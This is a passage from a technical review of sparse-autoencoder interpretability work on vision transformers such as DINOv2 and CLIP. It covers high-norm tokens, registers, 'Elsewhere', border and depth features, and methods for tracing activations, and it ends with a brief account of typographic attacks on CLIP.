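Only a dictionary trained on all tokens can show that the class token shares its features with patches while the registers have hundreds of their own. But this training weights each type of token by how many there are. In DINOv2 the class token is one of 261, so it provides under 0.4% of the training vectors. A feature that would improve only the class token's reconstruction has to compete with features that improve thousands of patches, which could be another reason why Fel and colleagues found just one class-only feature. Training a dictionary on only the class tokens of the same model, then looking for its directions in the all-token dictionary, would show how many class-token features the all-token dictionary missed.

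A feature can also depend on a part of the image where it isn't active. The "Elsewhere" features of DINOv2, for example, are active everywhere except on the object that causes them. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) treats which part of the image a feature depends on as a separate property, called information scope, and distinguishes features that encode local information from those that capture the wider context.

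## High-norm patches and registers: local and whole-image features

Two dictionary studies from 2026 disagree about the content of high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually long vectors. One found features that depend on the wider image, and the other found background and texture.

### Long vectors on plain background

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues gave the first systematic account of high-norm tokens. They worked mainly with the giant version of DINOv2, which has 40 layers. Most of its patch tokens had a norm (length) below 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Of the six model sizes compared, only the three largest had them.

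To find out what a long token contains, they trained linear models to predict various things from a single token:

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

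The aircraft result is the most informative because a patch of empty sky cannot distinguish one airliner from another, so a token there must have received the information from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks discard the local content of redundant patches and use their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

Models trained with registers had no high-norm patch tokens. In a model with one register, aircraft could be identified from that register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers.

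*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high-norm tokens to a few neurons. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly trained version of CLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one MLP were consistently very active on these tokens. Setting these neurons to their highest activation at any chosen patch and to zero everywhere else moved the high norm to that patch. Setting them to zero everywhere reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having high-norm tokens somewhere.

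### Two crops of the same picture

Ro, Choi and Kim, in *Beyond Semantics*, noticed that high-norm tokens jump to different parts of a picture when the frame moves by a single patch. They turned this observation into a test for individual features. For CLIP ViT-B/16, which sees 14 by 14 patches, the test works as follows:

1. Resize a picture to 15 by 15 patches.
2. Cut out two crops of 14 by 14, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The second is one patch lower and one patch further right.
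3. Run both crops through CLIP and the dictionary, and keep only the 13 by 13 patches that the crops share. Their pixels are identical, but their position in the frame and some of their surroundings differ.
4. Scale the feature's two activation maps so that each adds up to 1, and measure how far activation must travel to turn one map into the other. This is the earth mover's distance (EMD).

The contextual dependency score (CDS) of feature $j$ is the average distance over its $k = 5$ strongest images, divided by the diagonal of the shared grid:

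$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big), \qquad D = (p-s)\sqrt{2}$$

Here $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the two scaled maps for image $m$, $p$ is the number of patches along one side, and $s$ is the shift. For ViT-B/16, $D$ is $13\sqrt{2}$, or 18.4. The score is zero if a feature's activation stays on the same content, and 4 / 18.4 = 0.22 if all of the activation moves by four patches in every image.

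Most features had low scores, with separate peaks higher up. Ro and colleagues chose a cut-off for each model to separate the main peak from the others. For ViT-B/16 the cut-off was 0.14, so a feature that moves by four patches counts as high-scoring. They did the same for two larger models, one of which takes images 336 pixels wide:

| | CLIP B/16 | CLIP L/14 | CLIP L/14-336px |
|---|---|---|---|
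| Cut-off | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| The same distance in patches | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| High-scoring features | 7,247 of 24,576 | 4,881 of 32,768 | 10,445 of 32,768 |
| Ordinary tokens: activation of low-scoring features | 31.51 | 52.44 | 50.89 |
| Ordinary tokens: activation of high-scoring features | 1.66 | 2.69 | 8.94 |
| High-norm tokens: activation of low-scoring features | 10.39 | 25.40 | 89.31 |
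| High-norm tokens: activation of high-scoring features | 83.45 | 171.55 | 173.65 |

If these activations are totals for each group, high-scoring features account for about 89% of the activation on high-norm tokens in ViT-B/16, but only 5% on ordinary ones. The dictionary has therefore separated most of what distinguishes high-norm tokens, although its training used no labels identifying them.

The score measures only whether a feature's activation moves relative to the image content. Ro and colleagues interpret it more broadly, taking low scores as a sign of local information and high scores as a sign of information about the whole image. A feature that landed on a random patch each time would score about 0.37 on average without representing anything. A feature for black-and-white photographs that was equally active on every patch would score zero, although it concerns the whole image. A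 feature for position alone would move one patch diagonally relative to the content and score 1/13, or about 0.08, so it would count as local even though it ignores the content of the patch.

The published examples don't settle this. Low-scoring features have compact maps and reference images with an obvious common subject, while high-scoring features have scattered maps, and only some of these features have reference images that look related. One example, from L/14-336px, scores 0.32, near the value for random jumps.

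The representations of ordinary patches can also depend on their surroundings. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) describes a similar test in DINOv2, which keeps a background patch identical and changes what surrounds it. In models with registers, the representations of background within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8–20% more than those of distant background at the same image position. The difference peaked in the middle layers, faded towards the output, and was nearly absent in models without registers. The CLIP dictionaries describe only the last layer, so their scores may not apply to earlier ones.

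### Removing each group

To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens, then trained linear models on what was left. The models classified ImageNet images from the average patch token, labelled regions in ADE20K, and estimated depth in NYUd, a collection of indoor scenes. The ADE20K score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, while the NYUd score measures error, so a lower NYUd score is better.

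| Model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | NYUd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | None | 74.82% | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| | High-scoring | 75.54% | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| | Low-scoring | 64.86% | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| L/14 | None | 80.82% | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| | High-scoring | 81.28% | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| | Low-scoring | 78.30% | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| L/14-336px | None | 80.69% | 24.89 | 0.806 |
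| | High-scoring | 82.11% | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| | Low-scoring | 82.89% | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-scoring features cuts the ADE20K score by roughly half or more, which fits the view that they carry local detail. But these features also make up most of the activation on ordinary tokens, so removing them takes away most of what the dictionary encodes there. Ro and colleagues don't report a control that removes randomly chosen features with the same total activation, which would show how much of the damage is specific to local features.

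The high-scoring features are harder to interpret. Removing them slightly raised ImageNet accuracy in all three models, whereas accuracy should have fallen if they carried whole-image information that the classifier needed. Accuracy also rose in every size of DINOv2, SigLIP2 (another model trained on images with text) and DeiT3 (trained on labelled images) that Ro and colleagues tested. They suggest that the remaining vector may be easier for a linear classifier to use, even if the removed features contained useful information. The depth test provides little evidence about whole-image information, because the linear model also received the intact class token.

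The result for L/14-336px is odd because accuracy rises whichever group is removed, and rises most when the low-scoring features are removed. Ro and colleagues suggest that high-scoring features may become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution, since in the other model families, removing low-scoring features generally reduces accuracy less as model size increases. They also observe that this model has tokens with unusually high norms across much of the background, and that its low-scoring features are very active on high-norm tokens (89.31, against 10.39 in B/16), so the two groups are less cleanly separated than in the other models.

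Subtraction also leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error in the token. For L/14-336px this error is 11.5% of the variance, and a classifier can learn from it, so the 82.89% comes from the high-scoring features and the error together. Testing the high-scoring features' reconstruction alone would separate their contributions.

### Separate dictionaries for registers and high-norm tokens

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues trained one dictionary only on register tokens, from the version of DINOv2 Small with registers, and another only on high-norm patch tokens, from the version without them. Both sets of tokens came from layer 8. They counted the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms as high-norm, using the percentage Darcet and colleagues had measured in DINOv2 Giant.

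Varma and colleagues collected the nine patches that most strongly activated each feature and used Gemma 3 to caption them. Features from the register dictionary clustered into high-level semantic categories, while those from the high-norm dictionary clustered around background structure and texture. They found a similar organisation after projecting the activations into CLIP's space. They propose that high-norm tokens act as a "texture sink" that keeps structural information separate from the main processing.

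The captions may partly describe where the tokens lie. High-norm tokens in large models tend to lie on plain background, so captions of the patches beneath them would mention background whatever the tokens contained. The tokens that identified aircraft, for example, would have received captions about sky. Registers have no patch beneath them, and Varma and colleagues don't explain how they matched register features to image patches. If the captioner was given different kinds of image for the two dictionaries, that alone could produce different kinds of label.

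They also tested what happens when features are missing. For each image they set the five most active features to zero, put the decoded result back into the model, and measured how much less similar the final patch tokens became to the originals. They repeated this with the five least active features:

| Dictionary | Drop after removing the five most active | Drop after removing the five least active |
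|---|---|---|
| Registers only | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm tokens only | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm features for keeping the representation stable. But the second column is almost the same as the first, so the test gives very little evidence about which register features matter.

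The dictionary's settings may explain why. The method section describes an L1 penalty, but the training results describe TopK with six active features per token. If only six are active, the top five and bottom five have four in common, so the two tests remove nearly the same features. If "least active" instead includes features that were already at zero, removing them changes nothing, and the whole drop comes from replacing the registers with their reconstruction. That reconstruction is poor, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the original tokens. Inserting the reconstruction with every feature left on would show how much of the drop comes from the reconstruction alone.

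Varma and colleagues give another explanation, that registers have a general stabilising role. They infer this from an experiment in which they replaced registers one at a time with an average. The first replacement lowered similarity by about 0.01, and the second by about 0.50. After a large enough disruption, the same five features became the most active on every image, a pattern they call the Global Register Signature. If they are right, the 48% drop reflects a breakdown of the model and does not support the claim that the removed features were semantic.

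### Global context, texture or a constant?

The two dictionary studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| | Ro and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Three versions of CLIP | DINOv2 Small |
| Layer | Last | Layer 8 |
| Definition of high-norm | Longer than a fixed cut-off | Longest 2.37% |
| Training tokens | A random sample of patch tokens | Only high-norm tokens, or only registers |
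| Evidence about content | Movement between two crops | Captions of the strongest patches |

The choice of model is probably the most important difference. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the single-token tests on several models, using the 2% of output tokens with the highest norms in each. In DINOv2 Giant, a high-norm token gave the right ImageNet class 68.33% of the time and an ordinary one 50.04%. In OpenCLIP's Base model, the figures were 69.48% and 59.22%. In DINOv2 Small, they were nearly equal, at 57.00% and 55.61%.

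The long tokens in DINOv2 Small also didn't lie on redundant patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that this model has no real high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues selected a fixed percentage of tokens by norm, which always yields some tokens, so their high-norm dictionary may describe the longest of the ordinary ones. Strongly textured patches could well be among these. The finding of Varma and colleagues about texture might then be correct for DINOv2 Small but irrelevant to the tokens that Darcet and colleagues discovered.

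This explanation is uncertain because Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the last layer, and high-norm tokens can differ between layers. Ro and colleagues counted tokens with a norm above 100 in the second-to-last layer of DINOv2 Base, whereas Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers at the output of a model that size. Measuring the distribution of norms at layer 8 of DINOv2 Small would show whether that layer has a separate group of high-norm tokens.

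A third position is that high-norm tokens contain hardly any information about the image. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) measured the high-norm tokens of DINOv2 Giant in 500 images. Their average norm was 434.0, against 57.6 for normal tokens. On average, two high-norm tokens in the same image differed in direction by only 3.1 degrees, and the mean high-norm tokens of two different images differed by 5.5 degrees. Wang and colleagues could also predict this common direction from the model's weights alone.

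But a small angle between two very long vectors can still leave a large difference. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by

$$2 \times 434 \times \sin(2.75^\circ) \approx 42$$

which is almost three quarters of the length of a normal token. There is plenty of room in that difference for information about the picture.

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) makes a similar argument about the registers of the giant model. The register with the largest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, because a few enormous coordinates dominate the comparison. Normalisation shrinks these coordinates before the attention step, so attention can use the smaller coordinates that vary from image to image.

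High-norm tokens in large models therefore seem to have a large component that is nearly constant and a smaller one that depends on the image. The dictionaries of Ro and colleagues are consistent with this. In CLIP ViT-B/16, they use only 13 active features for a high-norm token, compared with an average of 30 for all tokens, and reconstruct it better. Some of the high-scoring features may represent the constant component, which would help explain why removing them does not harm classification.

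### What registers hold

The evidence about registers is also mixed. Varma and colleagues found semantic categories, while Fel and colleagues found that register-only features concern properties such as lighting and blur. Drexlin and colleagues' results are closer to those of Fel and colleagues. A decoder trained to draw a picture from the four registers alone recovered some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout. Adding registers to the average patch token also improved the prediction of a picture's mean colour, raising the explained variance from 0.735 to 0.820.

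But registers do contain information about objects. Jiang and colleagues found that a linear classifier using a single register from DINOv2 Large reached 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.6% using the class token. This information seems mostly redundant. When Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to a classifier that already used the class token and average patch of DINOv2 Base, accuracy went from 85.07% to 84.92%.

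Overlap between the information in registers and patches may explain much of the disagreement. Fel and colleagues looked only at features that are never active on other tokens, whereas a dictionary trained on registers alone, like that of Varma and colleagues, also includes features that registers share with patches. Registers could encode both objects and lighting, while other tokens also encode the objects but mostly not the lighting.

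A register may contain information about an image that the model doesn't use. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced every register at every layer of DINOv2 with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information specific to the image being processed. ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small model and stayed at 87.0% in the giant one. They conclude that registers act as constant biases in the attention steps.

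This seems to conflict with the abrupt drop in patch-token similarity that Varma and colleagues saw after averaging two registers in the small model. But Sun and colleagues measured classification accuracy, and patch tokens might change a lot without affecting the class. The two groups may also have averaged differently. Each register has its own typical value, so an average that mixed different registers would destroy the constants that the model relies on. Varma and colleagues don't specify which average they used.

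For the giant model, Sun and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with Lappe and Giese's finding that the class token draws mainly on registers in the last attention step, but both can be right. Lappe and Giese blocked either the registers or the patches in the last layer only, when much of the image information was already in the registers. If the registers are fixed from the start, the class token can still collect that information from the patches over many layers.

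### An experiment that could decide

DINOv2 Large would be a good model for a direct comparison. It has high-norm tokens, it is available with and without registers, and Jiang and colleagues have already found the neurons that create its long tokens. A researcher could train one dictionary on all its patch tokens and make two changes separately. The first moves the high norm from a patch of sky to a patch of brick in the same picture. The second keeps the patch and changes the picture around it. The three accounts predict different results for the features of the high-norm token:

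| What the token contains | High norm moved to a new patch | New picture around the same patch |
|---|---|---|
| Texture of its own patch | Features change | Features stay the same |
| Information about the whole image | Features stay the same | Features change |
| A constant | Features stay the same | Features stay the same |

A mixed result is likely, and the dictionary would then show which features belong to which row. Swapping in a picture of a different subject with similar colours and lighting would help separate information about objects from information about appearance. The same swap would work for registers in the other version of the model. Captioners should see whole images for both kinds of token, without knowing which kind they are labelling. To measure whether the model uses a feature, the researcher should replace its activation with the average for that type of token, since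 setting it to zero could also remove a constant the model needs.

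## Features tested by changing the image: "Elsewhere", border and depth features

When a classifier uses DINOv2's tokens to recognise rabbits, one of the three most important features is inactive on the rabbit but active across most of the rest of the image, and only if the image contains a rabbit. Fel and colleagues call features like this "Elsewhere" features and found them for several ImageNet classes, including foxes and cats, in the same dictionary that contains the position and register features.

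A heat map of such a feature would show bright grass around a dark rabbit. Fel and colleagues had to change the image to find out that DINOv2 does not recognise rabbits by the meadows they sit in. Someone who saw only the heat map and knew that the feature was important for the class "rabbit" would probably conclude that it does. That would be reasonable, since classifiers do take such shortcuts, as with the graffiti on freight cars.

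### Hiding random parts of the picture

They used RISE, a method that other researchers developed for explaining image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Cover random parts of the photograph.
2. Run the covered photograph through DINOv2 and the dictionary, and record the feature's activation.
3. Repeat with new random masks, for 8,000 runs in all.
4. For each location in the picture, average the activation over the runs in which that location was visible.

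As a formula, the score of location $i$ is

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1 \,\big]$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $m$ is a mask with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden locations, $\odot$ multiplies the two location by location, and $f$ gives the feature's activation.

Suppose, to simplify, that half of the masks hide the whole rabbit and half leave it visible, and that the activation is 1.0 with the rabbit and 0.2 without it. Every location on the rabbit then scores 1.0. A location on the grass is visible in both kinds of run, so it scores the average, 0.6. The map is brightest on the rabbit, although the feature is never active there.

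Fel and colleagues report that the animal was the region that mattered most to their "Elsewhere" features. A meadow detector would have depended most on the meadow. Using random masks also avoids cutting out the rabbit, which would leave a rabbit-shaped hole from which DINOv2 might still recognise the animal.

### How important a feature is for a task

The claim that these features rank in the top three depends on how Fel and colleagues measured importance. They worked with linear readouts, which calculate each class score as the inner product of a token $x$ and a learned vector $w_c$. Replacing the token with its reconstruction splits the score into one part per feature:

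$$w_c \cdot x \approx \sum_j f_j\, (d_j \cdot w_c)$$

The importance of feature $j$ for class $c$ is its average activation multiplied by how well its direction aligns with the readout:

$$\text{importance}_{j,c} = \overline{f_j}\,(d_j \cdot w_c)$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.05 and an alignment of 4 scores 0.2. A rarer feature with an average of 0.01 needs an alignment of 20 for the same score. For linear readouts, this measure agrees with several standard ways of assigning credit to inputs, and it provably does at least as well as any other measure on the usual tests, which remove or add features in order of importance.

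The measure favours features that cover a large area. DINOv2's ImageNet classifier takes the class token and the average of the 256 patch tokens as input. A feature that is active at 0.5 on 200 patches contributes 100/256, or 0.39, to that average, while a nose feature that reaches 5.0 on three patches contributes only 0.06. With equal alignment, the broad feature counts almost seven times as much. The broad feature does contribute to the class score, but its high rank doesn't mean that it separates rabbits from other animals. A feature that raised all 1,000 class scores by the same amount would look important for every class without changing any predictions. A more direct test would be to switch off an "Elsewhere" feature and count how many rabbits the classifier then misses.

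It is also unclear how common these features are. The paper describes them as recurring across a wide range of classes, and Fel and colleagues write in a blog post that each ImageNet class tends to have two dominant features, one for the object and one for everywhere else. They give no count of classes, and the published examples are all mammals.

### Is it negation?

Fel and colleagues interpret an "Elsewhere" feature as a logical statement, "not the object, but the object exists", and describe it as learned negation. The measurements show that the feature is inactive on the object, active around it, and dependent on it. Calling this negation makes the further claim that DINOv2 computes, for example, that each patch of grass around a rabbit is not part of the rabbit.

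A simpler explanation is that the gap over the rabbit comes from the dictionary's sparsity limit, which allows an average of only eight active features per token. Attention can carry the information that there is a rabbit to every patch in the picture. But the rabbit's own patches have more specific things to represent, such as fur and ears, so a weak "there is a rabbit in this picture" feature could be inactive there and stay active on the grass, where it has less competition. Fel and colleagues are more cautious in the version they published at a conference in 2026 than in their first one. They call the evidence "suggestive" of negation and mention evidence spread over the background as another interpretation.

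The dictionary could help decide between the two explanations because it calculates a value for every feature on every token before discarding the weaker activations. If the "Elsewhere" feature falls just below the cut-off on the rabbit's patches, other features are crowding it out. If its value there is far lower than on patches of a picture without a rabbit, negation becomes more plausible.

Fel and colleagues also suggest that such features might be useful because the classifier averages over patches, so evidence in the background could help when something hides part of the animal. But the classifier was added later and trained on the tokens of a finished DINOv2, so this benefit can't explain why the features arose. The cause would have to be in DINOv2's own training, perhaps in the requirement that different crops of a picture produce similar outputs.

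### Border features

Segmentation, the task of labelling every part of a scene, relies on quite different features. Fel and colleagues ranked features by their importance to a linear readout trained on ADE20K and found that the top 50 were all active along the outlines of objects. Some follow animals' ears or limbs, and others follow the edges of towers, rooflines or the spines of sea urchins. Their activation maps look much alike, with a thin band around an object.

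The evidence for border features comes from looking at the maps. A patch on an outline contains some of the object and some of the background, so a feature for patches with mixed content could look the same as a feature for borders. Shifting the picture by half a patch, so that a straight edge falls between two patches, could distinguish them. A feature for mixed content should then switch off, while a border feature should stay active on one or both sides of the edge.

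The conference paper's abstract overstates the role of boundary detectors when it says segmentation relies exclusively on them. An outline shows where a region ends, but the readout also has to classify the region, for example as ceiling or wall. When the Ohio State team suppressed DINOv2's sand feature, sand patches lost their label, so features for what lies inside a region matter too. That team used a different dictionary, but the readout's task was the same.

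Fel and colleagues also compared the directions of the 100 most important features for each task. These directions are more similar to one another than those of randomly chosen features and span fewer dimensions, especially for segmentation and depth. Classification uses a larger share of the dictionary, probably because its readout has more independent outputs. Fel and colleagues infer from these results that each task uses its own region of feature space. But part of the similarity must come from how the features were selected, because features that all align with the same few readout vectors will also tend to align with one another. A fairer baseline would be the top 100 features for a random readout with the same number of outputs.

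### Three kinds of depth cue

DINOv2 never receives distances in training, yet a linear readout can estimate from its tokens how far away each part of a scene is. Fel and colleagues trained such a readout on NYUd's indoor photographs, with the distances sorted into 256 bins, and took the 100 features that were most important for it. They then changed the pictures in five ways and measured how each feature responded:

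| Change to the picture | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Median blur over small areas | Suppress shadows |
| Blur over the whole picture | Remove fine detail |
| High-pass filter, which keeps only rapid changes in brightness | Emphasise lines and geometric patterns |
| Soft edge enhancement | Keep contours |
| Geometric warping | Distort perspective |

Each feature thus has a profile of five responses. Fel and colleagues plotted the profiles with UMAP, a program that places similar items close together on a flat map, and saw three clusters. They named each cluster from its profile and its reference images:

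| Family | Most sensitive to | What the reference images show |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Warping, high-pass filter | Lines that converge in the distance |
| Shadow | Median blur | Cast shadows and soft gradients of light |
| Changes in fine detail | Both kinds of blur | Places where a detailed area meets a smooth or blurred one |

Perspective, shadows and texture are all cues that people and other animals use to judge distance with one eye. Parallel lines seem to meet far away, shadows show where an object stands, and texture looks finer with distance.

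Masking could not have separated these families, because it shows which region a feature depends on. A filter is meant to remove one property from the whole picture and leave the objects in place, but these filters also change other properties. A median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes fine texture but leaves a shadow mostly intact if the shadow is much larger than the neighbourhood. A feature affected by this blur could therefore depend on texture. The shadow family stands out because blurring the whole picture affects it less and because of how its reference images look. Warping similarly distorts the shapes of chairs and tables along with the perspective of the room.

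The number of families is less certain than the existence of such cues. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues write that most of the depth features respond to a mixture of cues and only some are strongly selective. UMAP can also make continuous variation look like separate clumps. Because the readout was trained on images of rooms, the ranking may leave out cues that matter outdoors, such as haze.

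Other dictionaries contain similar features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), an earlier paper led by Fel, describes a DINOv2 dictionary of 16,000 features, including one for the shadows of dogs, and suggests that this feature may help with depth. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary shared by several encoders. Some of its features are active only for DINOv2, including one for groups of objects at different distances, one for surfaces that slope uphill and others for the tilt of the picture. All of these names come from inspection alone.

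### Tracing an activation back to its source

"Elsewhere" features are an extreme case of features that activate in one part of an image because of something in another. To find out how common this is in CLIP, Han, Kim and Kwak trained Matryoshka dictionaries on the layers of an openly trained ViT-L/14, each on 500 million ImageNet patch tokens. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, they trace individual activations back to the input patches that produced them, and call those patches the activation's effective receptive field.

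Their main method, AttnLRP, starts from one activation and works backwards through the dictionary's encoder and then through CLIP, layer by layer. At each step it divides the activation among the inputs according to how much each contributed. If 70% of a token's activation came through attention from another token and 30% from the token's own earlier value, those two get 70% and 30% of the token's share. The division continues until it reaches the patches. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, compared with 8,000 passes for a RISE map.

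In one picture, a feature named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the tracing led to spilled pills elsewhere. According to Han, Kim and Kwak, this feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature, "roaring face", depends on the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth. Reference images with the active patches marked would have suggested "floor" for "Despair" and perhaps "mouth" for "roaring face".

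To estimate how often this happens, they manually checked the first 100 features at each layer and flagged those whose strongest patches didn't match the traced ones. They flagged few features before layer 9, all of them active only on the class token, which doesn't correspond to a location in the image. The share peaked at about 14% at layer 22, where the flagged features included "knight in armour" and "three". This is close to the 15% of features in another CLIP ViT-L/14 dictionary whose activation moved between shifted crops.

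With 100 features, the margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, and Han, Kim and Kwak acknowledge that the flagging is subjective. The first 100 features also may not be typical. If these Matryoshka dictionaries have fixed levels, their first features should be the broadest and could depend on the wider image more often than later ones.

Tracing is a calculation on an unchanged picture, so it needs a check. Han, Kim and Kwak used an insertion test, which starts with a blank image and adds patches of the original one by one, starting with those a method ranks highest. The sooner the activation recovers, the better the ranking. For example, if a picture has three patches and the activation goes 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 with one ranking and 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 with another, the areas under the curves are 0.67 and 0.27, so the first ranking is better.

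At every layer tested, traced patches restored the activation much better than patches ranked by where the feature was active, and AttnLRP did better than three other tracing methods. The improvement was modest for features that are active on their own subject. The abstract also mentions suppressing activations, but the experiments cover only insertion. Insertion can show that certain patches are enough to activate a feature, but only deletion can show whether the feature needs them. For example, in a picture of two rabbits, a rabbit feature might still activate if either rabbit were deleted.

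### What a mask can't separate

The "Despair" feature supposedly needs both pills and a face, but a RISE map could not confirm that. Say that random masks leave the pills visible half of the time and the face visible half of the time, independently. The table gives the average activation for a feature that has a value of 1 when active and 0 otherwise:

| What activates the feature | Score of the pills | Score of the face | Score of the floor |
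|---|---|---|---|
| Pills and face together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Either one alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

In both rows the pills and the face stand out from the floor by 0.25, so the two maps look the same once scaled for display. Three edited pictures would distinguish the two cases, one with the pills hidden, one with the face hidden, and one with both hidden.

Masked pictures also differ from the encoders' training images, so an activation may change just because the picture is unusual. The insertion test is the most extreme case, since CLIP's input in the first steps is a few squares on an empty background. DINOv2 is slightly better prepared because its training hides patches from the student, but it replaces them with a learned vector, whereas RISE covers the pixels themselves. RISE offers some protection against this problem, because the unusual appearance lowers the scores of all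 locations to a similar degree and the map depends on the differences between them. Running the same masks for a grass feature would be a useful control. If its map also centred on the rabbit, the "Elsewhere" maps would be much weaker evidence.

Masking changes the pixels, so its effect on a token includes everything attention does between the image and that token. RISE can therefore link activity on the grass to a rabbit, but it doesn't show how the information reached the grass. The information could pass directly from the rabbit's patches or go through the class token or a register. Blocking attention to the rabbit's patches at chosen layers would show which, without changing the image.

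Finally, hiding a rabbit removes its fur, ears, colour and shape all at once, so a mask can't show which of them the feature responds to. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, approach this problem from the other end. They change a feature inside the encoder and draw the picture that the altered tokens describe. For a patch token $h$ on which the feature has activation $z$ and direction $w$, the altered token is

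$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z\, w$$

The factor $\gamma$ multiplies the feature's contribution, so $\gamma = 0$ removes it, $\gamma = 1$ leaves it unchanged and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. The edit applies only to the patches that hold at least 80% of the feature's activation. The result passes through the encoder's last layer, and a decoder trained to generate images from patch tokens turns it into an image. The encoders were SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In one example, two features had nearly identical reference images and maps, but changing one affected whether a pattern was present, while changing the other affected how dense it was.

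To test whether such drawings help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model various kinds of evidence about a feature and two new photographs that the encoder represents similarly. The model had to pick the one that activates the feature more, and guessing would be right half of the time. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
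| Reference images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Reference images and drawings | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Reference images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The drawings helped by one or two points for birds and cars, where the pictures are so alike that small differences matter, but made the predictions slightly worse on ImageNet. Ordinary photographs that don't activate the feature helped more in every column and are much easier to collect. The benchmark also leaves out any feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background. That rule excludes "Elsewhere" features, for which reference images and heat maps are the most misleading.

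## Written text and other attributes, found by comparing image sets

The experiments with masks and filters began with a feature and changed pictures to find out what activates it. Researchers can also begin with an attribute, such as the presence of writing, and search the whole dictionary for features that respond to it. In their paper on steering, Joseph and colleagues did this for writing, blond hair and landscape backgrounds in CLIP ViT-B/32. The method has three steps:

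1. Collect one set of pictures with the attribute, $D_A$, and another without it, $D_{\bar A}$.
2. Average each feature's activation over each set, and keep the features whose averages differ by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$F = \big\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)] + \tau \,\big\}$$

3. Ablate these features and measure whether the attribute still misleads the model.

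Suppose a feature averages 1.4 on pictures with writing and 0.1 on pictures without. The difference is 1.3, so the feature passes a threshold of 1. Another feature reaches 20, but only for the word "goose". If that word appears in 1% of the pictures with writing, the feature's average on them is 0.2, so it fails.

The selection also depends on what else differs between the two sets. If the only difference is a word added to a copy of each photograph, a feature can be selected only because of that word. But if the blond people in a collection also wear more make-up than the others, features for make-up can be selected too.

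### Written words in CLIP

Researchers knew that CLIP responds to written text before anyone trained a sparse dictionary on the model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues described neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name, such as a Spider-Man neuron that also responds to the word "spider". These neurons came from convolutional versions of CLIP, not from vision transformers.

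The same ability makes CLIP easy to mislead. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a finance neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Researchers call these manipulations typographic attacks, and they still work on many newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which written labels lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

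Dictionaries of CLIP's vision transformers also contain features for writing, as the letters ATP in Fry's tennis visualisation suggested. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* describes a PatchSAE feature that detects the word MILK. Its appendix shows features that respond to both the word and the picture for "blue", "tooth", "cake", "mouse" (the cartoon character) and "Christmas". Another feature responds to greetings, including "hello" and "welcome", which look quite different, so it seems to depend on what the words mean.

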